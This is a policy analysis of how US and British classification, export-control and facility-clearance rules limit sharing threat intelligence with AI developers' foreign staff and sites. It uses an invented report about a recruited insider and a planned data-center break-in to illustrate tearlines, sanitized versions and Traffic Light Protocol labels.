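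The hiring figures are better evidence that developers take the threat of spying seriously than that they can receive classified warnings, because the figures don't show how many of the former intelligence officers hold an active clearance. A former officer does not keep her access when she changes jobs. If her last background investigation is recent enough, the government can usually rely on it instead of conducting a new one, but her new employer still needs a qualifying reason for her to have access.

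Even an experienced team can't type a classified address into the company's ordinary search tool. It could copy the relevant logs onto an approved classified computer and search them there. For two addresses and three months of records from one office, that might take an afternoon. For a company with data centers in several countries, the logs could be enormous, and privacy law might restrict moving some of them to the United States. If the team found a match, it would need permission to tell the engineers who had to clean up the affected machines.

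A small team can also be asleep or on vacation when a warning comes in, and it is an obvious target for the hackers it is watching. A second team in London with British clearances would cover more hours and could receive British warnings. The teams would need permission to share reports with each other, so the company should ask both governments for a standing arrangement before a report arrives.

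A small cleared team still seems worth having for the intercepted message and other warnings that only a few people need, but it is a poor substitute for releasing server addresses to everyone who runs a firewall.

### Why export controls give different answers

Classification rules govern which employees may read the government's warning. Export controls can also restrict who may work with the company's own model, even if it contains nothing classified. A dispute in June 2026 showed that those controls can affect foreign staff suddenly.

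On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

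The department relaxed the order in stages. A letter of 26 June dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for listed organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (extracts in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, as it and Anthropic confirmed to the press (Nextgov, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). The final letter also ended the license requirement for "deemed exports" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

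A deemed export takes place when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's country. Export controls and classification rules define a foreigner differently:

- Under export rules a lawful permanent resident is not a foreign person, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Under NOFORN he is a foreigner.
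- Export rules look at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian citizen who has settled permanently in Britain may count as British for a deemed export, but an LAA would still depend on what the United States may release to India.

The June export order had no interagency review, unlike many decisions to release intelligence to an ally. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told Congress the order didn't need one.

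The order's legality is doubtful, at least for ordinary users. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that a person who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model's weights or source code, so the company has probably not released any technology to them. The essay distinguishes employees who work directly with the weights, because giving them access probably is a release. The government's legal position may therefore be strongest against the engineers who guard the weights.

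*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, concludes that Washington can now cut off users in allied countries from a frontier model overnight. Just Security warns that the department could issue a similar order against any developer's next model. It recommends that developers adopt technology control plans, with closer vetting for the few people who can move raw weights. Such a plan may help a British engineer keep her access to the weights, but the company's vetting doesn't count as a government clearance, so she could still be barred from reading a Secret report about who is trying to steal from the company.

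## Which companies, subsidiaries and data centers may hold it?

An employee with the required nationality and clearance may read a classified warning only if the government has also approved her employer, and she may keep a copy only on approved premises. Each approval covers a particular legal entity or building. US rules treat a developer's London laboratory as foreign if it is incorporated in Britain, even if the developer runs it and the San Francisco headquarters as one company.

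### Why a wholly owned subsidiary counts as foreign

The Code of Federal Regulations defines a foreign interest as any foreign government or its representative, any business organized under another country's law, and any person who is not a US citizen or national. An American developer that gives a classified report to even a wholly owned British subsidiary is therefore disclosing it to a foreign interest.

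Unlike a subsidiary, a London branch office that the American corporation runs directly is part of the same legal entity, so it isn't a foreign business. However, only an entity in the United States or its territories can get a US facility clearance, and a contractor's employees may not store classified material anywhere abroad that the US government doesn't control. The branch would therefore have nowhere to keep the report, and its British engineers would still be foreign nationals.

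### How a company gets a US facility clearance

A facility clearance is a government decision that a company is eligible for access to classified information up to a certain level. For most defense contractors, DCSA handles the process:

1. A government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors the company, which can't apply for itself. The sponsor has to show that the company needs access for a legitimate US or foreign government requirement.
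2. The company names its senior manager, security officer and insider-threat official, who all need clearances.
3. The company declares its foreign owners, lenders, contracts and other connections on a standard form.
4. The government examines the company's structure and its record of lawful conduct, and decides whether its foreign connections are acceptable.
5. If the company needs to keep documents, the government separately decides whether it can store them safely. It must also authorize any computer system before the company uses it for classified information.

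The first step, getting a sponsor, is the hardest for a developer that only wants to protect its own model weights. But the sponsor doesn't have to buy anything from the developer, because the Information Security Oversight Office's *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018) counts memoranda of understanding and other legitimate government requirements as "contracts or agreements". An agency could therefore sign a memorandum with the developer about defending the weights, and argue that the developer needs classified warnings to carry it out.

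The agency could also request a limited clearance, which covers only that agency's information and a single contract, agreement or "circumstance". The agency would have to show a compelling need and formally accept the risk. A limited clearance seems to best suit a developer with no other classified work. The company still has to meet the usual conditions, including having cleared managers, so it should start work on them well before any threat of theft arises.

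Outsiders can't easily tell which developers have a clearance. Companies aren't allowed to use their clearance in advertising, although a job advertisement may say that the post requires a personal clearance.

The government assesses a parent and its subsidiary separately. Normally the parent needs a clearance at least as high as the subsidiary's, but federal regulations let the government exclude the parent if the subsidiary will do all the classified work. A developer could put a few cleared Americans in a small US subsidiary and exclude everyone else. That subsidiary might be easier to clear, but it couldn't pass a warning to the parent, which probably owns the logs and controls the weights.

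### Foreign ownership, control or influence

A US company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has power over its management that could expose classified information or disrupt classified work. The power can come from shares, a contract or the right to choose a director, and it counts even if nobody has used it. Officials consider factors such as the foreign country's record of espionage and the sensitivity of the information.

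If the concern is a loan or a large foreign customer, the company may be able to change the contract, find other income or separate the staff who do classified work. For foreign shareholders, the government has several standard remedies:

| Remedy | When it may be enough | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat | The board certifies every year that it can keep classified information from the shareholder |
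| Security control agreement | The shareholder may have a board seat but doesn't control the company | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Special security agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board, and some access needs extra approval |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The foreign owner controls the company | Cleared US citizens take over the owner's votes, and the company has no special limits on access |

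The extra approval under a special security agreement is called a "national interest determination". It applies to Top Secret information and several other sensitive categories. In the invented case, the company would need one for the intercepted message but not for the two Secret paragraphs. ODNI would also have to agree, because the message belongs to a controlled intelligence compartment. Companies and law firms urged the Information Security Oversight Office to abolish these determinations. The office refused, but gave the agency that controls the information 30 days to respond.

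The government can also require a company to separate its networks from those of its foreign owner and the owner's affiliates, and the company generally can't share an address with them. Separate networks would make work difficult for an AI developer whose researchers in several countries work on the same code. A developer under American control would usually avoid the strictest remedies, but it could still be placed under a security control agreement if a foreign investor had the right to a board seat.

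### What changes for British, Canadian and Australian owners

The United States has a category, the NTIB entity, for US subsidiaries whose parents are all in countries in its "national technology and industrial base". The Code of Federal Regulations lists Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom as members alongside the United States.

These subsidiaries are still subject to the rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The main relief comes from section 842 of a 2018 defense law, which the regulation cites as an exception to the national interest determination. A British company's US subsidiary could therefore operate under a special security agreement and see Top Secret information without that determination. A subsidiary whose British parent had a Norwegian majority owner would not qualify, because every parent in the chain has to be in one of the listed countries.

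The category does little for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which are American or have an American owner. The exception helps foreign companies that have a subsidiary in the United States, but these developers need to get information from the United States to a foreign subsidiary.

### The Homeland Security program

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can make a company eligible without a classified contract. Through its Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program, DHS shares classified information about cyber threats with selected employees of companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. Each company appoints a cleared contact, and DHS takes on duties much like those of a contractor's own security officer.

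A developer's security chief could use such a program to hear about the attackers' aims or a suspected insider. But other agencies can't treat DHS approval as a facility clearance, and it doesn't authorize the company to store classified material. The chief could therefore attend a briefing in a government office but couldn't take classified details, such as the attackers' server addresses, back to the company.

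The program is open only to companies that don't need to store classified information, have no other classified contracts and aren't already eligible for access. A developer that sells a model to the Pentagon under a classified contract would have to rely on its facility clearance instead.

It is unclear whether developing AI counts as running critical infrastructure. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides which organizations may join the infrastructure program, so the department may be able to admit an AI developer. The official descriptions don't name any AI developer as a participant, but whether any has joined is unclear. The Department of Homeland Security's *Private Sector Clearance Program, Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* describes a request form that also covers private-sector clearances and research agreements. A developer that doesn't qualify for the infrastructure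 program could ask about those.

### The UK facility security clearance

*Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024), from Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires a supplier to have a clearance for each site where it will keep British information at Secret or above, or foreign information at Confidential or above. A clearance for a London laboratory therefore doesn't cover the same company's data center at another site.

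A supplier can't request its own clearance. It needs a sponsor, which can be a British government department, a cleared supplier, NATO or a foreign government that has a security agreement with Britain. The US government could therefore in principle sponsor a developer's London laboratory. However, *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, a guidance page from the Ministry of Defence office that handles these clearances, lists a contract at Secret or above as a key requirement, so wanting to receive warnings would probably not be enough.

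An American-owned company can still hold a British clearance. At least half of its directors, or of its UK management board, must be British nationals who live in the United Kingdom. If exactly half are British, the chair must also be British and have a casting vote. The director responsible for security and the people in charge of site security and vetting must be British too, though they may have a second nationality. The policy has no nationality rule for the cyber security officer, who may have the most use for threat intelligence such as a server address.

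A clearance also affects how the company raises money. The company must report any deal that would take a foreign interest's stake to 5 percent or more. It becomes a "critical supplier to government" under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which is meant to protect the country from harmful investments. For a fast-growing developer that often sells shares, these rules could be a bigger burden than installing new locks and alarms.

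Cleared suppliers may tell only British government personnel and other cleared suppliers about their status. The absence of any public record that an AI developer has a cleared British site is therefore very weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

British officials can show classified information to an uncleared company during pre-contract talks. The meeting must take place on government premises, and the company's staff need suitable vetting. This exception doesn't clearly cover a warning about hackers, but a similar arrangement would be the simplest way to brief a laboratory that doesn't need to keep a copy.

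### Checking and supplying a foreign site

An American contractor must confirm through DCSA that a foreign company's site is cleared, rather than rely on the company's word. Under DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the contractor gives DCSA the site's name and address, the clearance level required and the contract or project involved, and DCSA checks with the other government. The contractor needs an export authorization before it negotiates or awards the contract, and it must repeat the check every year.

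Britain's Industry Security Assurance Centre makes similar checks for British companies. The Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026) allows Secret material to go to an overseas site only if the site already has a facility clearance. The host country's security authority then oversees the material's protection.

Greece, Hungary, Israel, the Netherlands and Slovakia require a facility clearance even for British material marked Official-Sensitive, which is below Secret. Google has a data center in the Netherlands, so it might need a facility clearance to store a document there that its London staff could keep without one. These requirements come from a notice that covers defense programs, and the rules for a warning to an AI developer may differ.

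The report then has to travel through channels that both governments approve. In some cases a cleared employee may carry a US document abroad by hand, but only if it is classified no higher than Secret and with at least five working days' notice. Sending a person to see the document can take longer. The Ministry of Defence requires at least 35 working days' notice for most classified visits to the United States arranged through the British embassy in Washington, and 14 days for an emergency visit.

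Some pairs of countries have more detailed arrangements. The Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), a list last updated in December 2026, includes Britain's procedures with Australia and Canada for handling and sending classified information.

### A US developer with a London laboratory

If the American parent has a Secret facility clearance and permission to store documents, the FBI can brief its cleared American staff in San Francisco and leave the two server addresses there.

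The British subsidiary has to get the addresses through the British government, whose officials can brief vetted staff once the originator agrees. The laboratory can keep the document if its site has a British clearance; otherwise the British government keeps it. An American employee who reads a US copy at the embassy can sign it out for the day if her work requires it, but she can't leave it at the laboratory overnight.

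Neither office may load the addresses into a monitoring system that both use. A detection rule containing a classified address is also classified, so it can run only on an authorized system. Even if London staff can't see the rule, the software might copy it to sensors abroad. An alert on an engineer's screen could also reveal the address.

Moving the logs is easier than moving the addresses, so the London office can send its logs to the cleared team in San Francisco. The two governments can also approve a secure link between cleared sites, but the company would have to keep that link separate from the software that monitors its everyday network.

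### A London laboratory that wants US material

A British laboratory can't get a US facility clearance in its own name, so it has to get a report through the British government. With the originator's consent, British officials can brief the laboratory's vetted staff on government premises or let them keep the report at a cleared site. The same applies to a British subsidiary with an American owner, such as Google DeepMind.

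An independent British laboratory could instead set up a US subsidiary and seek a clearance for it. The subsidiary might avoid the national interest determination as a National Technology and Industrial Base (NTIB) entity. In exceptional cases, the US government can give a foreign-owned company limited eligibility without the usual remedies for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Some of the company's managers could then be British if Britain gave assurances about them, but its security officer could not be British.

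Getting a US subsidiary cleared would probably be a waste of effort if the laboratory's defenders work in London. The subsidiary's clearance doesn't extend to its British parent, and the usual remedies for foreign ownership are meant to keep classified information away from the foreign owner. The laboratory would do better to look for a British sponsor.

If the laboratory had a cleared site with an approved computer system, its staff could search their logs there for the addresses. They couldn't put the addresses into monitoring software shared with colleagues in California. The laboratory would need government approval to send classified material back to the United States, even an address that came from there, because that is an international transfer too.

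### A US-owned data center in the United Kingdom

Google's data center at Waltham Cross would need its own British clearance to keep a Secret report, and Google may not have a good reason to ask for one. The site's manager needs to know which doors, cables or machines to check. Officials could tell her this in a government office if she has the right vetting and the originator agrees. The report could stay in that office or at a cleared laboratory in London.

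If the site did need to hold documents, it might not have to secure the whole building. The Ministry of Defence lets suppliers do classified work in part of their premises, as long as they keep uncleared visitors out of that part. A small secure room would be much more practical than vetting every engineer who comes to replace a hard drive.

Having a room approved for classified information would not make the machines next door suitable for it. A firewall that protects customers' traffic is an ordinary commercial system, often with administrators in several countries. Loading a classified network address into it would put that address on an unapproved system and might also disclose it to administrators abroad. So a briefed manager could inspect the building but couldn't block the address on the data center's network.

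### A data center outside the Five Eyes

Even if the originator lets Norway pass a warning to a company, Norway may find it hard to tell which company at Narvik should get it, because Nscale, Microsoft and OpenAI may all depend on the same machines. A US clearance for Microsoft would not cover Nscale or the Norwegian site.

Norway decides under its own law who at the data center is eligible for a briefing and whether the site can store the report. If an American contractor wanted to send classified material there, DCSA would ask the Norwegian government to verify the site's clearance. If the site weren't cleared, the report would have to stay with Norwegian officials. An American employee might read a copy at the US embassy, but that is in Oslo, about 1,000 kilometers away.

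Classified addresses couldn't go into the companies' shared monitoring systems. A detection rule that protected OpenAI's weights might run on software that Microsoft or Nscale controls, so a single upload could disclose the addresses to several companies and their staff abroad. Norwegian officials could instead ask the companies for their logs and search them on a government system.

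## How can a classified warning be rewritten so that a whole company can use it?

An official who can't release a report to everyone who needs it can ask the originator for a version without the details that made it secret. The new version usually omits something useful to defenders, and how much it omits depends on the kind of warning.

Take an invented report about a plan against an American AI developer, with one British source and one American intercept:

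> **SECRET//SI//FGI GBR//NOFORN**
>
> (S//FGI GBR//REL TO USA, GBR) A British source who handles payments for the state hacking group Slate Heron says the group has recruited Martin Hale, a network contractor at the company's London office.
>
> (S//SI//NF) In a telephone call intercepted on 3 March, a Slate Heron officer said that two people posing as cooling engineers would enter the company's data center at Narvik, Norway, on the night of 14 March. Hale had sent him the floor plan through a file-transfer site that the group runs. The report gives the site's web address.

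The second paragraph makes the whole report NOFORN, and Britain must agree before the FBI tells the company anything from the first paragraph. If both governments consent, a security chief in San Francisco who is cleared for intercepts could hear the whole report, but she couldn't share it with the people who supervise Hale or guard the building.

### Tearlines

A tearline is the part of a report that gives its substance without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operational details. Analysts traditionally put it below a line on the page, so that a reader could tear it off and pass it on. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. It dates from 2012 and was still on the Federation of American Scientists' list of directives in July 2026.

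Agencies generally have to include tearlines in threat reports, even those marked ORCON, with exceptions for products such as finished analysis from several kinds of source. The tearline should suit the widest possible readership, and its facts and judgments have to be consistent with the original. An analyst may replace Hale's name with "a contractor" but can't change the city to protect the source.

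Agencies are allowed to leave some kinds of information out of a tearline, and these make up nearly all of the invented report. The warning about Hale is arguably counterintelligence information, Britain may have restricted its paragraph, and the intercept belongs to a controlled compartment. An agency could therefore follow the directive and still produce a tearline that was almost useless to the company.

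A stricter rule covers threat information that nobody has evaluated yet. If the information identifies a specific US person, a US location or a method of attack, the agency must issue an unclassified tearline with it. The tearline must indicate how credible the source is, using "undetermined" if the agency can't judge. The rule's wording seems to cover this warning, because the developer counts as a US person and posing as cooling engineers is a method of attack. But the rule is listed under domestic threats, and both of the company's buildings are abroad. The FBI could cite the rule in an argument with the originator but shouldn't count on it being accepted.

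If a tearline is missing or too vague, the FBI can request a better one, but the company can't because the procedure is for intelligence agencies. The FBI has to say who will use the tearline and why. It can suggest wording and appeal a refusal, much as it can when requesting foreign release.

The originator generally has seven calendar days to answer a routine request. If the FBI asked on 4 March, the answer could arrive on 11 March, three days before the break-in. The deadline is 24 hours for an urgent request, which must involve an imminent threat to US persons or to the United States, including its critical infrastructure. The FBI could argue that the company is a US person under threat, and should do so on the first day because the directive requires a written justification for the faster deadline.

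### A version for the Five Eyes governments

With consent from both originators, the analyst could write this:

> **SECRET//FGI GBR//REL TO USA, FVEY**
>
> (S//FGI GBR//REL TO USA, FVEY) The state hacking group Slate Heron has recruited a contractor with network access at the company's London office. The group plans to send people disguised as maintenance staff into the company's data center at Narvik, Norway, in mid-March.

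The rewritten warning omits the telephone call, the British source's job, Hale's name, the web address and the exact night. It also replaces "cooling engineers" with "maintenance staff", a detail that could have come from many conversations. If only four people in the group knew about the cooling engineer disguise, a leak of it would quickly lead the group to the officer's telephone.

The American originator has to approve removing the intercept marking and releasing this version to four governments. Britain has to approve sending its information to Australia, Canada and New Zealand. British officials can investigate Hale, whose name they already have, and the other governments can look for similar recruits at the company's offices in their own countries. But the company can't read this version, because the release marking covers only governments, and Norway can't read it either.

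Norway needs a separate text. One method in the foreign disclosure directive from the Director of National Intelligence is an annex that can be detached from the rest of the report. An annex for Norway could be very short:

> (S//REL TO USA, NOR) Two people posing as cooling engineers plan to enter the data center at Narvik on the night of 14 March.

All of this information comes from the American intercept, so Britain's consent isn't needed. The Norwegian police can't plan an arrest around "mid-March", so the annex includes the exact night and the disguise, which the Five Eyes version omits. The originator may accept the risk of releasing these details to a handful of readers in one country. The FBI's request should also ask for permission to tell the site's manager. The FBI shouldn't wait for emergency release, which is only for events expected within 24 hours.

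The analyst could have saved several days by writing for release from the start. An earlier directive, ODNI's *ICD 208*, encouraged agencies to write the basic report outside the special compartments and note that a more restricted version existed. The current edition, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), mentions alternate versions and sanitized text alongside tearlines. Here, the analyst would write the Five Eyes version first and put Hale's name and the call in a supplement. This adds work to every report, including the many that no foreign partner or company ever asks for, but it is probably worth it for reports about AI developers with large offices abroad.

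### Briefing a few people in London

Somebody at the London office needs Hale's name. An oral briefing might give them the name without leaving a document at the company, but the release rules still apply, because they cover speech as well as documents.

Britain can arrange this briefing largely by itself. The information about Hale's recruitment comes from a British source, so British officials can share it with a vetted manager in London without asking Washington, provided they leave out the floor plan and Narvik. The manager could then preserve records of Hale's activity and quietly limit his access. She wouldn't know that his next job for the group was to help with a break-in eleven days after the intercepted call, so she might reasonably decide to watch him for a month.

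Originators may agree to a briefing even when they would refuse to hand over a copy, and a briefing lets the listener ask questions. It works better for a name or a date than for a long list of web addresses, and the company needs someone cleared to hear it. Department of Transportation officials told GAO that only infrastructure companies with suitably cleared staff could take part in some classified briefings.

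### An unclassified version for all security staff

Lowering the report's classification wouldn't help the rest of the security team much. Downgrading changes the level of the information, while sanitizing removes some of it, and a Confidential report still requires a clearance. Only an unclassified text can go to everyone. The originator decides, and under an archived directive, ODNI's *ICD 710*, should choose the lowest appropriate classification. After arrests at Narvik, the originator might declassify the date and the disguise, because the group would know by then that somebody had discovered them. Before the break-in, staff might get this:

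> **TLP:AMBER+STRICT**
>
> State-backed groups are recruiting contractors at technology companies and may try to enter data centers disguised as maintenance staff. Until the end of April, phone the supplier to confirm every maintenance visit, escort all visitors, and review which contractors can see building plans.

Both governments have to agree that this text reveals nothing classified. It no longer names the group, the company, either city or Hale. The warning period extends well past 14 March so that the date doesn't stand out.

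The web address could go out separately, in a list of several hundred malicious sites that doesn't mention Slate Heron. A detection engineer in London might search her logs for every site on the list and find that Hale's laptop had sent a large file to one of them. She would have found the insider without reading anything classified, but she might assume the laptop was just infected and ask Hale to bring it in.

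Sending a warning to all security staff is also risky because Hale works on the company's network and may well see it. Mentioning London or Narvik could alert him, so the originator has good reason to keep the text general even if the sources were safe.

| Defensive action | Full report | Five Eyes version | Unclassified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate Hale quietly | Yes, but headquarters can't tell his manager | Britain can, because it already has his name | No, unless the web address leads to him |
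| Have police at Narvik on the right night | Only if Norway gets the annex | No | No |
| Check maintenance visitors at every site | Only as an unexplained order | No, because the company can't read it | Yes |
| Search all the company's logs for the web address | Only on a classified system | No, because the address is gone | Yes, if the originator allows the list |

### The Traffic Light Protocol

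The label on the unclassified version comes from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of four labels that tell recipients how far they may pass information on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol and states that it is not a formal classification scheme. The labels have these meanings:

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only.
- **TLP:AMBER** allows sharing with people in the recipient's organization and its clients who need to know. Adding "+STRICT" limits it to the organization.
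- **TLP:GREEN** allows sharing within the recipient's wider community, such as security teams at other AI developers, but not on public channels.
- **TLP:CLEAR** allows sharing with anyone.

TLP labels don't depend on citizenship. A company can give a TLP:AMBER warning to a British engineer in London and an Indian engineer in Zürich on the same terms as an American in San Francisco. That makes TLP much easier for a multinational to use than REL TO, though a TLP label doesn't cancel a NOFORN control on the same document.

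TLP defines "clients" as people or organizations that receive cyber security services from the recipient. A firm that runs the Narvik data center for the developer is a supplier, so even ordinary TLP:AMBER may not let the developer warn the guards there. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from Spain's national cyber security institute (INCIBE), advises recipients to consult the information's author before giving it to third parties. The FBI could save that step by naming the data center operator as a permitted recipient in the warning.

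### What survives in public advisories

Governments publish advisories that draw on what they know about hackers, and these give some idea of what sanitizing leaves behind. In July 2026 agencies from all five partners, and from eight other European countries besides Britain, published NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026). They attributed a long campaign to Center 16 of the FSB, a Russian security service, and described it in steps:

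1. The hackers scan the internet for routers that still accept default passwords for remote management.
2. They instruct the router to copy its settings to a file, often with one of two names that the agencies give.
3. The router sends the file to a server that the hackers have rented or broken into.

The agencies also listed two software flaws that the group exploited and the network ports that companies should block. They didn't name victims or explain how they linked the activity to Center 16. Norway wasn't among the signatories, but the advisory is TLP:CLEAR, so the manager at Narvik could change his routers' settings the day it came out.

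The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) were far less specific in their joint statement of 22 June on frontier AI and cyber risk. They named no attacker or target and gave no technical indicators. They told business leaders to reduce unnecessary connections, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and prepare for incidents, and acknowledged that these actions "are not new".

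A security chief could use the statement to get money for replacing old systems, and a review of access permissions might happen to limit what Hale could reach. The chief couldn't tell from it whether anyone was attacking her company. But the agencies wrote it to get executives' attention, so it is poor evidence of how much detail sanitizing removes. The router advisory is better evidence, and it kept plenty of detail.

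Some advisories give more detail. In August 2026, the FBI and two military partners published *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure*, which attributed QTFY to a named company in Nanjing. The advisory described the company's business ties to units of China's Ministry of State Security and included a timeline of targets from 2018 to June 2026. Companies could also download two files of indicators. The advisory named NASA and other government targets but described private ones only in general terms, such as "a US biotechnology company".

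They said the information came from incident response and investigative techniques, which helps explain the level of detail, since evidence from a victim's server is often easier to publish than a telephone call between two conspirators. The latest event in the timeline was also about two months old by publication, and most were much older. By contrast, a warning about a break-in planned for next week has to come out while the source is still in place.

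On 8 September, three US agencies issued an advisory, listed in NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026), accusing Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and identified Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets. Two days later the advisory was also on the website of WaterISAC, a security group for water utilities, as *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The targeted developers could probably see much of this activity in their own usage records, so the agencies had less to hide than they would in a warning about a recruited contractor.

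These four publications show that agencies can release an attacker's name, methods and infrastructure. Readers can't judge from them how often agencies do this, because reports too sensitive to sanitize never become advisories. None of the four identifies an insider or gives the date of a future attack.

### Are unclassified indicators enough?

One view is that most defense needs only unclassified technical information. An engineer can block a server without knowing who rents it, and changing a router's default password keeps out criminals as well as the FSB. The agencies that issued the router advisory said that many of the methods it described overlapped with those of other hackers, including the group known as Salt Typhoon, and that the recommended measures should also work against those hackers. A company can also add an unclassified server address to every monitoring system it runs.

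The weak point is that indicators quickly go out of date. In *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners say they believe that most hackers linked to China now route their traffic through large networks of hijacked home routers and other devices. One such network infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. Several groups may share a network, and the devices in it change constantly. The traffic usually comes out in the same region as the target, so an attack on the London office might seem to come from a house in Reading.

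Lists of bad addresses work less well against this, and the NCSC summary uses the term "IOC extinction" for indicators that disappear as fast as defenders discover them. The recommended defenses include continuously updated threat feeds, learning what normal connections look like, and accepting only approved devices. All of this is unclassified, so the argument for unclassified information still holds, but methods and habits are a better basis for it than lists of addresses.

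The opposing view is that warnings about attribution, intent and insiders lose their value when agencies make them general. This seems right for insiders. Suppose the London office has 60 contractors and an investigator needs two days to check each one. A warning that names Hale limits the work to one two-day check. Without the name, the company needs 120 working days to check everyone, or has to put dozens of innocent people under suspicion at once. General advice to "review contractors' access" would be sensible in any year, so it gives the company no reason to start with Hale.

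Plans also lose most, but not all, of their value. Guards who telephone the supplier about every cooling engineer may stop the two intruders on 14 March without knowing that they were coming. But the guards have to keep making these calls for weeks at every site, and they would probably turn the intruders away at the gate, when the police could have arrested them there.

It is harder to decide whether attribution belongs in the version for the whole company. The QTFY and distillation advisories show that attribution can be published in great detail, and an executive can use it to decide what to protect. But she can't learn from an advisory about a hundred other targets that the group has now chosen her company. A single classified sentence giving the right person that fact may be more useful than 36 published pages.

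### How companies rate what they receive

I found no survey of AI developers on this question. The available audits mostly concern critical infrastructure and cover all government threat sharing, so they don't measure sanitized intelligence separately. The oldest figures come from a 2010 GAO survey of 56 industry representatives. Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010) reports that only 27 percent said they were getting timely and actionable threat information to a great or moderate extent. Dark Reading's *Cybersecurity Tensions Between Public, Private Sector* reports that the figure for access to classified or sensitive information was 16 percent.

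In 2023 GAO asked 14 federal agencies and seven other organizations what made sharing difficult:

| Problem | Organizations that reported it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 13 |
| Late sharing | 10 |
| Information that recipients couldn't act on | 9 |

Two-thirds of the respondents were government agencies, so the responses aren't just customers' complaints. Three of the ten respondents that complained of lateness were outside the government. GAO's *Improving communication could strengthen federal efforts* reports that infrastructure operators also said federal threat information could be very beneficial.

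Official reviews of the agencies have been more favorable. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) cites a 2023 report in which the intelligence community's inspector general concluded that agencies' sharing of threat information was timely and adequate. The inspector general was testing whether agencies were meeting a 2015 law on information sharing. Even if an agency sends an indicator promptly once it is unclassified, a company can still receive it too late if declassifying it took three weeks. CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, planned to make it easier to extract the unclassified parts of indicators from classified systems, which would directly address that delay.

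CISA also runs an automated service for exchanging indicators, and its record shows why volume is a poor measure of success. The inspector general for CISA's parent department found limited progress in the quality of the information (DHS OIG, 2022). Between 2020 and 2022, participants fell from 304 to 135 and shared indicators dropped by 93 percent, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. Volume then recovered, from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but most came from one company (DHS OIG, 2025). The number of users was still 65 percent below its 2020 peak, according to HSToday's *OIG*.

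AI companies have their own reasons to want fewer and better warnings. Joyce (2026), a vice president at Google's threat intelligence group, told Congress in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* that a security team handed thousands of software flaws in no order of priority faces "immediate patch fatigue". Chris Meserole said at the same hearing that sharing channels should favor meaningful and actionable information over volume. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The list of several hundred sites that hides Slate Heron's address also gives security teams many entries without priorities. The FBI could reduce this problem by marking twenty entries as urgent, including the group's site.

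## Do the sharing schemes of 2026 solve the problem?

Rewriting a warning to fit the release rules doesn't change the rules themselves. President Trump could have changed them through the two directives on AI security he signed in June 2026. The directives give US agencies more reason to talk to developers in San Francisco, but the published texts do very little to help the British engineer in London or the Norwegian manager at Narvik.

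### What Memorandum 11 orders

Most of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. Section 4(c) concerns protecting it. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure America's most advanced AI. The partnerships may include:

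- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies can't undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security for "our Nation's data centers"
- technical support similar to what defense contractors get

Because of the word "may", an agency could comply by running a joint exercise and sharing no intelligence. The phrase "our Nation's data centers" also seems to exclude the data centers in Waltham Cross and Narvik, even if they hold American model weights. Help with vetting could be useful abroad, since an agency might check the British engineer's background for her employer, but the check wouldn't give her a clearance or entitle her to read US intelligence.

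The FBI received the memorandum but isn't one of the agencies that section 4(c) directs to form partnerships, which is a little odd given its role in insider cases. Agencies are supposed to coordinate their contacts with companies only "when practicable", so a developer could have a partnership with the NSA and still have to build a new relationship with the FBI.

The memorandum's published text has no rule for releasing intelligence to a company's foreign staff or sites. Agencies must carry out the memorandum consistently with existing law, and the text does not relax NOFORN, the third-party rule or the limits on non-citizens' access. A classified annex, due by 3 September, could contain such a rule, but a developer might have to learn of it from an official authorised to disclose it.

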